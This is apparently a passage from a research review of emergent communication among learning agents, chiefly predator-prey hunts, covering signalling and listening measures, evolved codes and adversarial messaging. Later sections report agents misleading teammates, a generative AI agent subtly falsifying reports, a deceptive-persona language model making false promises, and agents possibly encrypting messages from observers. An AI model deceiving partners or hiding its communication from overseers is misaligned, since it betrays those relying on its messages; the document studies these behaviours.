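SLIM also lets agents look back at earlier messages. This helped in the search, since a stationary prey is still where a teammate saw it ten steps ago. It did not help on the narrowest channels, and Canesse and colleagues suspect that the messages there had too little room to keep places, times and senders distinct.

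### A population with and without signals

Sending a message uses an animal's energy and may not help it survive. *Jevolution* (Huang, Hooda and Gupta, 2026) describes a simulation that starts with 70 rabbits and 8 wolves, which feed, breed and die on a 64×64 grid. An AI model chooses the actions of both species. Rabbits can use energy to signal danger, food or "follow", but wolves cannot signal.

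The researchers ran six pairs of simulations, each lasting 90 seconds, with signals on in one simulation of each pair and off in the other. Rabbit numbers, on a normalised scale, were 0.0095 lower on average with signals on. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.0772 to 0.0602, which is consistent with signals helping the rabbits, harming them or making no difference.

Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about learned signals in a hunt, because the designers fixed the meanings, the AI model did not learn during the runs, and the prey did the signalling. Switching signals off also saved the energy used to send them, so that energy use could have offset any benefit from better information. Huang and colleagues point out that separating the two effects would take further experiments, such as blocking signals only at the receiver.

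### When to expect a gain

The table compares the main hunts on the points where they differ.

| Experiment | What a predator cannot sense | What the team must do | Policies | What predators send | Effect of the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim and Giles | Its teammates | Fill four squares around the prey | One for all | Strings that evolved with the policy | Reliable captures |
| Yong and Miikkulainen | Its teammates | Touch the prey once | Separate | Positions | Slower learning |
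| Maisonhaute and colleagues | Anything outside a limited view | Bring both hunters close to the prey | Separate, unless averaged | Observations | Higher rewards |
| *Robust and Efficient Communication* | Anything outside its view | Catch each prey with at least two predators | One network, with identity numbers | Learned messages | Needed only at higher penalties |
| Ding and colleagues | Distant teammates and everyone's plans | Keep a predator near each prey | One network | Encoded observations, on request | Moderate gain |
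| Hu and Krishnamachari | The prey, until someone finds it | Bring all predators to the prey | One network | Learned messages over a radio channel | Gain or loss, depending on the system |

A message channel helps when one predator knows something that would change what a teammate should do, and the teammate cannot learn it soon enough by watching. The gain is larger when a capture takes several predators and a failed attempt greatly reduces their reward. Predators that share one policy also have more to gain, since they cannot rely on fixed roles to keep out of each other's way.

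A message channel adds nothing when all the predators already have the information, when none of them has it, or when roles and the prey's movements make a teammate's best move obvious. Yong and Miikkulainen's hunt is close to the last case.

A message channel can also slow learning, even where it would eventually help the hunt. The risk is greatest when predators receive a lot of information before they know how to use it, or when messages arrive unpredictably. Experiments by Yong and Miikkulainen and by Jim and Giles suggest that designers can reduce this risk by letting predators learn to hunt first and respond to messages later.

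## What the messages say and whether anyone acts on them

A team that can send messages may hunt better than a silent team for reasons that have little to do with the messages' content. Jim and Giles's predators may have used their board partly as private memory, and some of CLOVER's advantage over silence came from a change in training. To show that signals produce a strategy, researchers also need evidence about what the messages depend on and whether other agents act on them.

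Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling from positive listening in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages vary with what it sees or intends, and positive listening if the messages it receives change what it does. For example, a predator shows positive signalling if it posts 1 whenever the prey is to its north, and a teammate shows positive listening if it turns north on reading the 1.

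Lowe and colleagues found agents that sent clear signals even though their partners did not act on them.

### Signals without listeners

In the experiment, two agents whose interests only partly overlap play many separate rounds of a simple game. Both can see two tables of rewards, which determine what each agent earns from the pair of actions they choose. Before acting, one agent sends a symbol and the other sends one back.

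The agents did not learn to signal when the reward tables stayed the same in every round, but when the researchers drew new tables at random for each round, an agent's message predicted its next action fairly well. This looks like communication, since each agent does better if it can anticipate the other's choice.

Lowe and colleagues then trained other pairs the same way, but replaced each message with a random symbol before it reached the other agent. The table shows how much information the original message carried about its sender's next action, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

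| Training | Two actions | Four actions | Eight actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random symbols delivered instead | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Messages predicted the sender's actions about as well when no other agent could read them as when they could. This happened because most of these agents compute the action and the message from the same internal layers. As an agent learns, those layers come to group situations by the action it is about to take, so the message tends to reflect that action whether or not the message is useful. When separate networks produced the action and the message, the effect mostly disappeared.

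In the neural-network systems CommNet and IC3Net, an agent chooses its move from the same list of numbers it sends as its message, so its messages are bound to vary with what it sees and does. That correlation is therefore almost no evidence that the predators in these systems communicate.

The agents in the reward game had little to gain from using the messages, because another network could predict an agent's action from the reward tables about as accurately without the message as with it. Predators in simple tag similarly have little to gain from using messages.

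### Setting the message by hand

To detect listening, an experimenter can change a message, hold everything else fixed and see whether the receiver acts differently. Lowe and colleagues turned this into a measure called the causal influence of communication. For a single situation, it is

CIC = Σ *p*(*m*) *p*(*a* | *m*) log₂ [*p*(*a* | *m*) / *p*(*a*)],

where *p*(*m*) is the probability of message *m*, *p*(*a* | *m*) is the probability that the receiver takes action *a* after that message, and *p*(*a*) is the probability of the action averaged over the messages. The sum runs over all messages and actions, and the experimenter then averages the result over many situations.

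Suppose the experimenter tries each of two messages half the time. The receiver goes north 90% of the time after one message and 10% after the other, and otherwise goes south. Overall, it goes north half the time. Each of the two likely combinations of message and direction has probability 0.45 and contributes 0.45 × log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.38. Each of the two unlikely ones contributes 0.05 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or −0.12. The influence is the total, 0.53 bits. If the receiver goes north 70% of the time after either message, every logarithm is zero and so is the influence.

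The formula resembles Grupen and colleagues' measure of coordination, except that here the experimenter chooses the messages instead of only observing the agents.

Influence should be calculated separately for each situation. Suppose that in half of all situations the first message sends the receiver north and the second sends it south, and in the other half the directions are reversed. Averaged over all situations, the receiver goes north half the time after either message, so a measure based on those averages would be zero even though the receiver follows the messages closely each time.

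The algorithm in Lowe and colleagues' paper sets *p*(*m*) to the probability that the sender chooses message *m* in that situation. If the sender always chooses the same message in a given situation, the formula gives zero, no matter how strongly the receiver responds to messages. Giving every message equal probability avoids this problem.

In the reward game, changing the message made almost no difference to the receiver in 89% of games with two actions, 98% with four and 99.9% with eight. The published averages look large because their scale starts at 1.386, the natural logarithm of the number of possible messages (four), instead of at zero. The average for the smallest games, 1.408, is only 0.022 above that starting point.

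A high score shows that a receiver reacts to messages, but not that its reactions help. The basic version also covers only the receiver's next action, while a message in a hunt may matter ten steps later.

A cruder test is to switch off the channel in a trained team by replacing every message with zeros. Lowe and colleagues advise against relying on this test, because neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on. A team that has never received all-zero messages may hunt badly when it does, even if its usual messages contained nothing useful.

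The test can also show how little a team depends on its messages. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), agents on a six-by-six grid succeeded in 89.4% of trials with their learned messages and 88.6% when the researchers set every message to zero. When the agents could see only part of the grid, the figures were 31.9% and 30.3%. The paper presents the drop as confirmation that the agents use the messages. They may, but nearly all of their success evidently came from something else.

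For comparison, *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a game in which only the sender knows the target. The receiver chose correctly 99.9% of the time with the true message, 50.3% with a shuffled one and 50% with none. Changing the symbol while holding the receiver's situation fixed shifted the probability of its action by 0.998 on average. The receiver does better than chance here because of the message's content, but according to the paper, this doesn't make the symbols readable to people.

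### Training agents to signal and to listen

Agents often fail to use a channel even when it would help them. If a sender posts random symbols, the receiver does best to ignore them, and if the receiver ignores them, the sender has no reason to post anything better. Even if the messages become slightly informative by chance, they won't change what the receiver does when one action is clearly best without them, because they carry too little information to justify choosing another. Standard training methods also reward some randomness to make agents explore, which pushes the sender back towards random symbols.

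Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, added two terms to the training objective to get agents past this point. The term for positive signalling favours a high value of

I(*m*; *x*) = H(*m*) − H(*m* | *x*).

H(*m*) measures how unpredictable the sender's messages are overall, and H(*m* | *x*) measures how unpredictable they remain once we know what the sender has experienced. If a prey is equally likely to be north or south and the sender has two symbols, subtracting the second quantity from the first gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits when the sender picks symbols at random, 0 − 0 = 0 bits when it always sends the same symbol, and 1 − 0 = 1 bit when it uses a different symbol for each place.

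Maximising this quantity directly led to poor solutions, so Eccles and colleagues still increased H(*m*) but steered H(*m* | *x*) towards a target, usually about half its maximum, so that the sender's messages stayed partly random in each situation. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) extended this bias to messages made of real numbers.

For positive listening, the receiver learns to predict what it would do without the messages, and earns a bonus for acting differently from that prediction. The bonus is the sum, over all actions, of the gap between the action's probability with the messages and its predicted probability without them. If a receiver that can only go north or south would go north 50% of the time without messages but 90% with them, the gap is 0.4 for each direction and the bonus is 0.8.

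Neither term rewards useful communication. A sender can report irrelevant details, and most ways of responding to a message do harm. The terms are only meant to get the agents using the channel, after which the ordinary reward can improve the code.

Eccles and colleagues tested them on two tasks. In the first, the sender and receiver each see one handwritten digit, and the receiver must name the sum of the two. The second, Treasure Hunt, resembles a search for stationary prey. Treasure lies at the bottom of one of four tunnels. A finder can see it from below but can't reach it, while a collector can reach it but, without the finder's help, would have to search the tunnels one by one. The table shows the share of 50 training runs in which the agents learned to communicate usefully.

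| Bias | Adding digits | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Positive listening | 88% | 64% |
| Positive signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

In the digit task, each bias made the channel more useful to the other agent, which then began to learn as well. Rewarding the sender for influencing the receiver, an idea from earlier work, produced no successful runs. A sender can influence the receiver with messages that don't depend on anything the sender has seen, so this reward did not encourage it to develop a code.

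The Treasure Hunt codes were often crude. In a typical run, the finder went to the rightmost tunnel, stayed there and reported whether the treasure was in it. When the finder sent one particular symbol, the treasure was in that tunnel 75% of the time, compared with 25% for a guess.

Eccles and colleagues then took over the channel after 100 steps and sent the collector that symbol continuously. The collector reached the tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when it received the finder's own messages. In the best run, the figures were 41 and 85. This is good evidence of listening, because the researchers chose the message and the collector went to the place it indicated. Sending a different constant symbol would have been a closer comparison, since the finder's own messages often indicated other places.

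More recent work supports the idea that the hard part is getting communication started. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, trained two simulated robot arms that held a bar between them, with the target position hidden from one arm. The other arm could send it two bits at each decision. The arms succeeded in 94% of attempts with a code written by the researchers, but in 56% with a learned code of the same size, which was not significantly more than the 49% without messages. Two bits were therefore enough, but the arms had not learned to use them well.

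Success rose to 86% when Chauhan and Bera instead started the learners with a receiver that had trained on the written code. A sender can learn from its mistakes much more easily if its partner already responds sensibly to messages. The result also means that a comparison with silence can underestimate how much messages could help a team, because it measures the value of the code the agents happened to find. Agents trained with RIAL reached 69% on the same task and did beat silence.

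### Two commands for a blind predator

Some evolved codes are simple enough to interpret. Rawal and colleagues designed a hunt in which a predator could succeed only by following messages. One predator could move but could not sense the prey or its partner. The other saw everything but stood still, and sent the blind predator a number at every step. They swapped roles halfway through each trial, so both had to learn to send and to follow. The prey stayed still and reappeared somewhere else after each capture.

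To decode the messages, Rawal and colleagues fixed the sighted predator and the prey in place, put the blind predator on each square of the 100-by-100 grid in turn, and recorded its move. When blind, one predator moved only down or left, and the other moved only up or left. Each move corresponded to a fixed number that the sighted partner sent, and straight borders divided the grid into large regions where that number stayed the same.

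Two commands are enough because the grid wraps around, so a predator can reach any column by continuing left. Such a code is easy to evolve, and it is readable partly because it is so limited, but it makes trips longer. A predator needs about 50 moves on average to reach a random square with four directions, and about 99 with two.

The blind predator almost certainly used the messages, because it had no other information about the prey and the teams still caught more than one prey per trial on average. Searching all 10,000 squares blindly would have taken far longer than the 500 steps they had.

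The messages here work as instructions and don't describe where the prey is. Chauhan and Bera proved a related result for narrow channels, where the best message depends on how much the receiver would gain from each of its actions. That may be much less information than the sender sees. In their tests, codes meant to describe the whole situation lost 47% of the value of communicating, with the same number of bits. Even an excellent code may therefore have no symbol that means "prey to the north-east".

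The two predators also used different codes to send messages to each other. Neither received its own messages, so they didn't have to use the same code. In a second experiment, one sighted predator guided two blind ones, each over its own channel. Rawal and colleagues swapped the blind predators' neural networks once in every trial, so each network had to follow messages from either channel with no indication of which one they came from.

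This produced a common code, which the two networks responded to the same way even though their internal weights were quite different. The two channels still carried different commands for the same square, perhaps because the sighted predator was guiding its partners in from different sides.

### A symbol whose use depends on the board

Jim and Giles's code is much harder to read. They recorded what their predators sensed, read, posted and did during hunts, and grouped similar entries. The table shows five of the six lines they printed from a one-bit team.

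| Where the prey is | Board the predator reads | What it posts | Where it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares away, north | 0000 | 0 | North |
| Two squares away, north-west | 0010 | 0 | West |
| Two squares away, north-east | 0001 | 0 | East |
| One square away, south | 1001 | 1 | South |
| One square away, south | 0111 | 1 | West |

In the last two lines, whether the predator moves south or west depends only on the board. The predator posts a 1 either way, so a 1 doesn't indicate where its sender is going unless the reader has other information. The same is true of 0, which accompanies three different moves.

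Jim and Giles concluded that it was "very difficult, if not impossible" to explain the evolved languages, and saw no pattern in how the predators used 0. But in all six lines of their excerpt, the predator posts 0 when the prey is two squares away and 1 when it is one square away, so 1 might mean something like "I am next to the prey". The full policy has 512 entries, though, and a pattern in six of them could easily be an accident. Even if the pattern held throughout, it would show only what the symbol depends on. Testing how the symbol affects the other predators would require flipping it during a hunt and watching how they respond.

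*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) presents an algorithm that automatically extracts rules from agents' messages, and notes that how to interpret such messages still hasn't been studied extensively.

Jim and Giles also estimated how many meanings each symbol might need to carry. They assumed that a predator has nothing useful to report except what it senses and where it will move next. Its 32 possible observations and four moves make 32 × 4 = 128 possible meanings. A string of *l* bits gives 2^*l* words, so the average number of meanings per word is at most

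128 / 2^*l*,

which is 64 with one bit and 32 with two.

Many of the 128 combinations never came up in actual hunts of the straight-running prey, so the bound fell to about 38 meanings per word for one-bit teams and 20 for two-bit teams. A word could still have many meanings, depending on the state of the board. Jim and Giles compare this to the English word "drive", which can refer to a compulsion, a storage device or steering a car, depending on context.

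They turned this into a rule for choosing the size of a language. Designers should lengthen the strings until the number of possible boards exceeds the number of meanings per word. With *n* predators and strings of *l* bits, there are 2^(*l* × *n*) possible boards. Four predators with one-bit strings have 16 boards for up to 64 meanings, which is too few. With two-bit strings, they have 256 boards for 32 meanings, which is more than enough.

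The rule fits their results fairly well, especially with the observed figures. One-bit teams had 16 boards against either prey. With the straight-running prey, those boards had to cover about 38 meanings, and adding a second bit improved the hunt. With the random prey, there were at most 16 meanings, and a second bit did not help.

Jim and Giles call the estimate pessimistic, because a team may hunt well without reporting everything its members know. The estimate also assumes that predators can tell which context applies to a word. A predator sees the other words posted in the same step but has no memory of the earlier board that the sender was responding to, so it may not always know which of the word's meanings is intended.

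### Codes that refer to other places and times

*From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports codes with some features of human language. The agents forage rather than hunt, but the task resembles a joint capture because two agents must pick up an item in the same step. They move on a five-by-five grid, see only the three-by-three block around them and cannot see each other. Each can send one of four symbols per step.

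In the first game, two items have different scores, and each agent sees only one of the scores. The agents succeed if they both go to the higher-scoring item. In the second game, the agents are frozen for six steps while two items appear at different times. They must then collect the items in the order they appeared, and can exchange messages only when they stand next to each other.

A language is compositional if it builds messages from reusable parts, as English does with "red ball" and "red box". The researchers looked for this by measuring topographic similarity. For pairs of situations from the first game, they calculated the rank correlation between how much the items' scores and positions differed and how much the messages differed. A correlation of 1 would mean that the more two situations differ, the more their messages differ, and 0 would mean no relation.

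Groups of three agents with four symbols scored about 0.31, and larger groups generally scored higher, up to a point. A score of 0.31 shows some order in the code, but far less than a grammar. Two situations can also have similar messages without any part of the message standing for the score or the position.

The other feature is displacement, the ability to refer to things that are not here and now. In the second game, the researchers trained a simple statistical classifier on 3,500 message sequences and tested it on 1,500 others. It did better than chance at identifying where and when an item had appeared. Those events were over before the agents could talk, so the messages carried information about the past.

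All of this concerns positive signalling, so Lowe and colleagues' warning applies. The foraging agents choose their actions and their messages from the same internal memory, the kind of design that produced empty signals in the reward game. An agent heading for the item on the left might send different symbols from one heading right. A classifier could then work out the item's position from the messages even if they reflect only the sender's plans.

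Other results make it likely that the agents used the messages. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues trained some groups for the first game without a channel and compared them with groups that had one, using cases where both items had high scores, so that neither agent could guess the answer from its own item. Agents with messages succeeded 85% of the time, against 60% for silent agents that could see each other and 40% for those that could not. Seeing a partner therefore made up for only some of the missing information. The researchers do not report replacing messages in a trained group, a test that would have shown how much each feature of the code mattered.

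### Partners that do not share a code

Two agents can learn to understand each other without using the same code. When Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues trained two foragers only with each other, the pair succeeded in 98.7% of trials. When they paired a forager with a copy of itself, success fell to 6.5%. Each had learned to read its partner's messages but not its own, much like Rawal and colleagues' two predators. Agents trained in groups of three could understand their own copies without special training, and succeeded with them 94% of the time.

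In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver picks an action without seeing the state. Each state has exactly one correct action. The sender never learns what the receiver did, only whether they earned a reward.

The agents always reached perfect coordination, but they sometimes disagreed about what a signal meant, with the receiver responding to it differently than the sender would have. Agents that disagreed in this way could not learn to coordinate with new partners. Shared meanings reliably emerged only in groups of at least three agents in which every agent interacted with all the others.

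Chauhan and Bera found that codes from separate training runs are also incompatible. In their easiest task, an aerial observer directs a ground vehicle to one of four areas. Partners trained together succeeded 98% of the time, while partners from different runs succeeded 14% of the time. The best hand-written controller that used no messages succeeded 24% of the time, so messages in another run's code were worse than no messages. Matching up the symbols of the two codes recovered less than a quarter of the loss, which suggests that the teams had not simply chosen different labels for the same meanings.

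A predator team can hunt well using a code that only its members understand. But such a code limits what researchers can conclude from decoding it, because a symbol that means "go left" in one team may mean something else, or nothing, in another team trained the same way.

### Tests for a claim that signals made the strategy

These results suggest five tests of whether learned signals caused a collective strategy, listed here with the explanations each would rule out.

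| Test | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Train a silent team from scratch with the same rewards, senses and learning method | The channel came with better training, or the team fails only because it is used to having messages |
| Let each agent read back its own messages but nobody else's | The channel served as a memory |
| In a trained team, swap messages for real ones from other hunts and hold everything else fixed | Messages vary with events but nobody uses their content |
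| Send a chosen message and check that the receiver responds as the code predicts | The researchers have misread the code |
| Record how the team's formation changes, as well as its reward and next moves | Messages affect small choices but not the strategy |

The choice of replacement message in the third test can change the result. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, studied language models that pass each other internal numbers instead of text. On one set of mathematics problems, adding a message raised a small model's score by 15 percentage points. A message about a different problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so more than half the gain came from having a message of the right general kind, and only 6.7 points came from its information about the specific problem.

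On easier problems, messages lowered the same model's score by just 1 point because two larger effects nearly cancelled out. An irrelevant message lowered the score by 6.2 points, and relevant content raised it by 5.2. Zhang and Emu also compared the sender's message with one that the receiver wrote for itself using the same amount of computation, a comparison close to the second test in the table.

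None of the predator-prey experiments described so far passes all five tests. Jim and Giles ran only the first test. Rawal and colleagues' blind predator plainly followed instructions, but it only needed guidance to a fixed spot, and the hunt required no joint manoeuvre. Eccles and colleagues took control of the channel and used it to steer the collector, but again only one agent had to act on the message.

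The fifth test is probably the most important for an encirclement, and it would be easy to run in simulation. Researchers could save the messages from a hunt in which the predators closed in from the north and south, then play them to the same team as it begins to close in from the east and west. If the signals organise the encirclement, the formation should turn or break up. If the predators keep closing in from the east and west, they are coordinating by some other means.

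## Signalling when interests conflict: silent prey and false messages

Most of the predator teams described so far shared a goal. A code develops under those conditions because the sender and the receiver both do better as the messages become clearer. If the receiver's gain is the sender's loss, the sender learns to make its messages less clear.

Suppose a prey hides in the north or the south with equal probability and can send one bit to a predator, which gets a single strike. If the bit always gives the prey's true position, the predator learns to follow it and always succeeds. If the bit always gives the wrong position, the predator learns to strike at the other one and still always succeeds. The prey does best when the bit is independent of its position, because the predator then has to guess and succeeds only half the time. A consistently false message therefore works only on a receiver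 that still interprets it as true.

Most conflicts are only partial. In an economic model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's reveals some of what it knows, and less as their interests diverge. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) studies the same question with learning agents. A sender sees a target on a circle and sends a message, and a receiver then picks a point. The receiver's own target lies a fixed angle away from the sender's, from 0° (identical interests) to 180° (opposite interests). The agents communicated in proportion to how far their interests agreed, and could still learn to communicate when partly in competition.

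A rough calculation shows why honest messages can still benefit a sender whose interests partly conflict with the receiver's. Suppose each agent loses one point for every degree between the chosen point and its own target. Without messages, both lose 90 points on average. If the sender reveals its target exactly, the receiver loses nothing and the sender loses one point for every degree between their targets. Full honesty is therefore better for the sender than silence only when the targets are less than 90° apart.

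The paper also distinguishes communication from manipulation, in which a sender changes the receiver's behaviour at the receiver's expense. The causal influence measure cannot separate the two, because a false message that sends a predator to an empty corner influences it just as much as a true message that leads it to the prey.

### Rewards and silence in IC3Net

IC3Net's gate lets an agent withhold its messages, so Singh and colleagues could test whether agents learn to do this when speaking would cost them reward. In their search for a stationary prey, predator *i* receives at each step

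*r*ᵢ = −0.05 × δᵢ + 0.05 × (1 − δᵢ) × *n*^λ × |λ|,

where δᵢ is 1 while the predator is still searching and 0 once it has reached the prey, and *n* is the number of predators on the prey. The exponent λ sets how far the predators' interests agree. The table shows what one predator on the prey receives per step.

| Setting | λ | One predator on the prey | Three predators on the prey |
|---|---|---|---|
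| Cooperative | 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0 (0.05 according to the text) | 0 (0.05 according to the text) |
| Competitive | −1 | 0.05 | 0.017 |

In the cooperative setting, a predator that brings two teammates to the prey triples its reward. In the competitive setting, it loses two thirds of its reward because the predators divide a fixed 0.05 between them. In the mixed setting, the predators' interests don't really conflict, since a teammate's arrival doesn't change a predator's reward per step.

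Singh and colleagues recorded how often the gates opened on a 5×5 grid. Cooperative predators sent messages almost all the time. Predators in the mixed setting sent them less consistently. Competitive predators rarely sent any, and those that did stopped after reaching the prey. They found similar patterns in the cooperative and competitive versions of a search task in *StarCraft*.

They explain the competitive predators' early messages by saying that a group searches faster when its members communicate. But a predator benefits from hearing its rivals' messages, which doesn't explain why it would send its own. All the predators ran the same network, so if one learned to send messages during the search, the others would have too, and this may have helped the habit persist.

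The prey also had a gate and a channel to the predators. It received a reward of 0.05 per step until a predator reached it, and nothing afterwards. In every setting, it learned to stay silent. This took longer when the predators were cooperative, because the prey shared its network's weights with them and they were learning to communicate at the same time.

The prey's silence is an interesting but limited result. The prey could not move, so its only real choice was whether to send a message, and it could not use a misleading message to help it escape. It also shared a network with the predators, which left it little room to develop its own way of encoding messages. A prey with a separate network and the ability to run might have learned to send the predators the wrong way.

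### Prey that overhear the predators

Cooperating predators can have a reason to hide their messages from their prey. Vanneste, Van Wijnsberghe and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Communication Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two predators to pursue two prey. Each predator had to chase one particular prey, but only its teammate knew which. The predators could send each other a single number, which they learned to use through a version of DIAL. In one condition the prey could also read this number, and could use it to work out which predator was chasing which prey.

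The predators' best scores, averaged over five training runs, were −43.6 without messages, −17.6 with a private channel and −24.0 with a channel the prey could overhear. Predators that could see their own targets scored −18.6, so private messages fully made up for the missing information. By this measure, the gain from messages was about a quarter smaller when the prey could overhear them.

Averaged over the whole of training, predators with an overheard channel scored worse than silent predators (−129.2 against −119.8), but the scores varied so much that this difference means little. A best score may come from a moment when the prey had temporarily fallen behind in training, so best scores probably understate how much being overheard hurts the predators.

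In both conditions, the predators developed a working code that identified the right target, but they did not learn to hide its meaning from the prey. This may be because the sender's error signals during training came from its teammate's mistakes and contained no information about what the prey could learn from the message. Vanneste and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn to encrypt their messages.

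### One self-interested agent in a trusting team

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a team already has a code and one member no longer shares the team's goal. They used three tasks, none of them a hunt. In two tasks, six agents earned rewards for covering squares that no agent had visited before, across a whole grid in one task and only in its right half in the other. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without blocking each other.

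The researchers first trained a cooperative team. They then replaced one agent with a self-interested one, which learned to maximise its own reward while the others' policies stayed fixed. Its training accounted for how its messages changed its teammates' actions and how those actions affected its reward. Finally, they let the team learn again with this agent present. The table shows average returns, with the self-interested agent's return in brackets.

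| Condition | Whole-grid coverage | Half-grid coverage | Reaching goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative team, no messages | 63.2 | 38.9 | 22.4 |
| Cooperative team, messages | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| One self-interested agent, unable to send | 58.6 (45.5) | 47.5 (27.6) | 28.0 (17.8) |
| One self-interested agent, able to send | 45.6 (103.7) | 34.8 (90.9) | 8.9 (37.7) |
| Same, after the team retrains | 60.8 (32.9) | 50.8 (10.4) | 27.1 (5.6) |

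The self-interested agent's return more than doubled in every task when it could send messages, while its teammates did much worse. It gave no weight to their rewards, but it had not been trained to harm them. Misleading them increased its own return because they were competing for the same squares or paths. When the researchers put it in a separate half of the grid, where it had nothing to compete for, its messages did not affect either side's performance.

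Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder on the cooperative agents' messages. It recovered what these agents had seen, but produced false maps and goals from the self-interested agent's messages. This alone doesn't prove deception, since the decoder would also fail if the agent encoded the truth in a new way. But the researchers also decoded the teammates' own estimates of which squares the team had covered, and found that the self-interested agent's messages had distorted them.

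Retraining restored most of the team's performance. The self-interested agent then earned less than it had when it could not send messages, though its returns varied widely. Its teammates may have learned to ignore its messages, or even to draw information from them, as the predator did with the prey that always named the wrong place. The experiment shows that a team can adjust to one misleading sender. Blumenkamp and Prorok leave the case where both sides keep learning to future work.

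Predators could have the same incentive whenever they compete for the reward, as in IC3Net's competitive setting or when only the predator that makes the capture is rewarded. Predators that share the whole reward do not have this incentive.

A sender can also mislead its partner with distortions small enough to keep its messages credible. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a generative AI agent knows the true values of several squares and reports them to a partner, which chooses first. The informed agent often changed a 2 to a 1 or a 1 to a 2, which was enough to steer the partner towards worse squares while keeping the reports plausible.

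A sender that makes the same promise whatever it intends soon loses its influence. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) measured how much language models' messages revealed about their next action. Models with a benevolent or neutral persona revealed about 0.5 bits, while a model with a deceptive persona revealed 0.02 bits. The deceptive model made false promises in 89% of the rounds in which it defected, but sent much the same messages in 75% of the rounds in which it cooperated. Its partners came to distrust it, and both sides ended up defecting. A model that always did the opposite of what it promised would score high on this measure, although the paper treats a low score as a sign of lying.

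### Messages disturbed by an outsider

Messages can also become false without any change in the sender's goals. In *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026), an attacker altered the messages that reached one agent at a time. The attacker knew the agents' networks in full and chose the changes most likely to cause bad decisions, unlike a radio channel that loses messages at random.

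Three predators had to cooperate to catch six randomly moving prey. The team earned 10 points per catch and lost half a point for each predator whose attempt failed. Some teams shared their full observations, while others used RIAL to learn a code with four possible messages. The table shows the effect of one of the strongest attacks when it disturbed about three quarters of the steps.

| Hunt | What predators send | Reward, undisturbed | Reward, disturbed | Prey caught, undisturbed | Prey caught, disturbed |
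|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Observations | 42.4 | 31.4 | 4.68 | 4.24 |
| Grid | Learned messages | 38.8 | 39.5 | 4.33 | 4.43 |
| With diagonal moves | Observations | 35.6 | 19.4 | 3.96 | 2.94 |
| With diagonal moves | Learned messages | 35.5 | 29.7 | 4.07 | 4.08 |

The attacks harmed the teams with learned messages much less. None significantly reduced the number of prey these teams caught. Their reward fell in the hunt with diagonal moves, and the reward formula implies that this came from failed attempts, which rose from about 10 per hunt to about 22.

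Learned codes may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack. Each learned message consisted of two numbers, both either 1 or −1, so any two messages were at least 2 units apart. The attacker could move a message by only 1 unit, at most halfway to its nearest neighbour, so it could distort a message but not replace it with a different one. Standen and colleagues point out that a receiver could remove small changes by rounding each message to the nearest valid one, and that an attacker would then have to substitute whole messages, but they did not test this.

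The predators may also have largely ignored the learned messages. In the grid hunt, the attack changed the targeted predator's action in 11% of disturbed steps with learned messages and 56% with shared observations. Either a code with well-separated symbols or a team that hunted mostly without its code would produce this pattern. A silent team trained on the same task would have helped distinguish these explanations. Some attacks improved performance, so the predators had evidently not learned the best responses.

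### What trust costs

The two-predator hunt used earlier to value a single bit can also show what a false one costs. A joint strike earns 10 points and a failed attempt loses 2. Predator B follows A's message a share *w* of the time and otherwise relies on its own guess, which is right with probability *q*. Compared with guessing every time, a true message gains the team 12*w*(1 − *q*) points on average, and a false one costs it 12*wq*. If a share ε of the messages is false, the overall gain is

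12*w*(1 − *q* − ε).

Both the gain and the loss grow with *w*, so B cannot rely on messages more without also losing more when they are false. Following them helps B only while ε is below 1 − *q*. This means fewer than half the messages can be false if B's own guess is no better than a coin toss, and fewer than a tenth if B guesses right 90% of the time.

Blumenkamp and Prorok's results show that a self-interested agent's messages can lower its teammates' return by more than cooperative messages had raised it. Messages had raised the cooperative team's average return by 3.9 in whole-grid coverage and 6.7 in the goal task. Letting the self-interested agent send messages then lowered its teammates' return by 13.0 and 19.1 in those tasks. In half-grid coverage, the gain of 14.0 and the loss of 12.7 were about equal.

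A team can improve this balance by trusting some messages more than others. In *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, Piazza and Behzadan (2023) propose that agents judge whether a sender is behaving cooperatively before they accept its messages. This should help against a predator that visibly hunts for itself. It may fail against the attackers in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2021), which move exactly as cooperative agents would and alter only their messages.

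Xue and colleagues instead trained a filter to estimate which messages are false and reconstruct the originals. Since an attacker could learn to get past a fixed filter, they trained theirs against a growing collection of attackers, which improved its worst-case performance. Predators that can see one another can check some messages more simply. If a teammate announces that it is going north and then runs south, the message was false.

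## The view that shared codes endanger oversight

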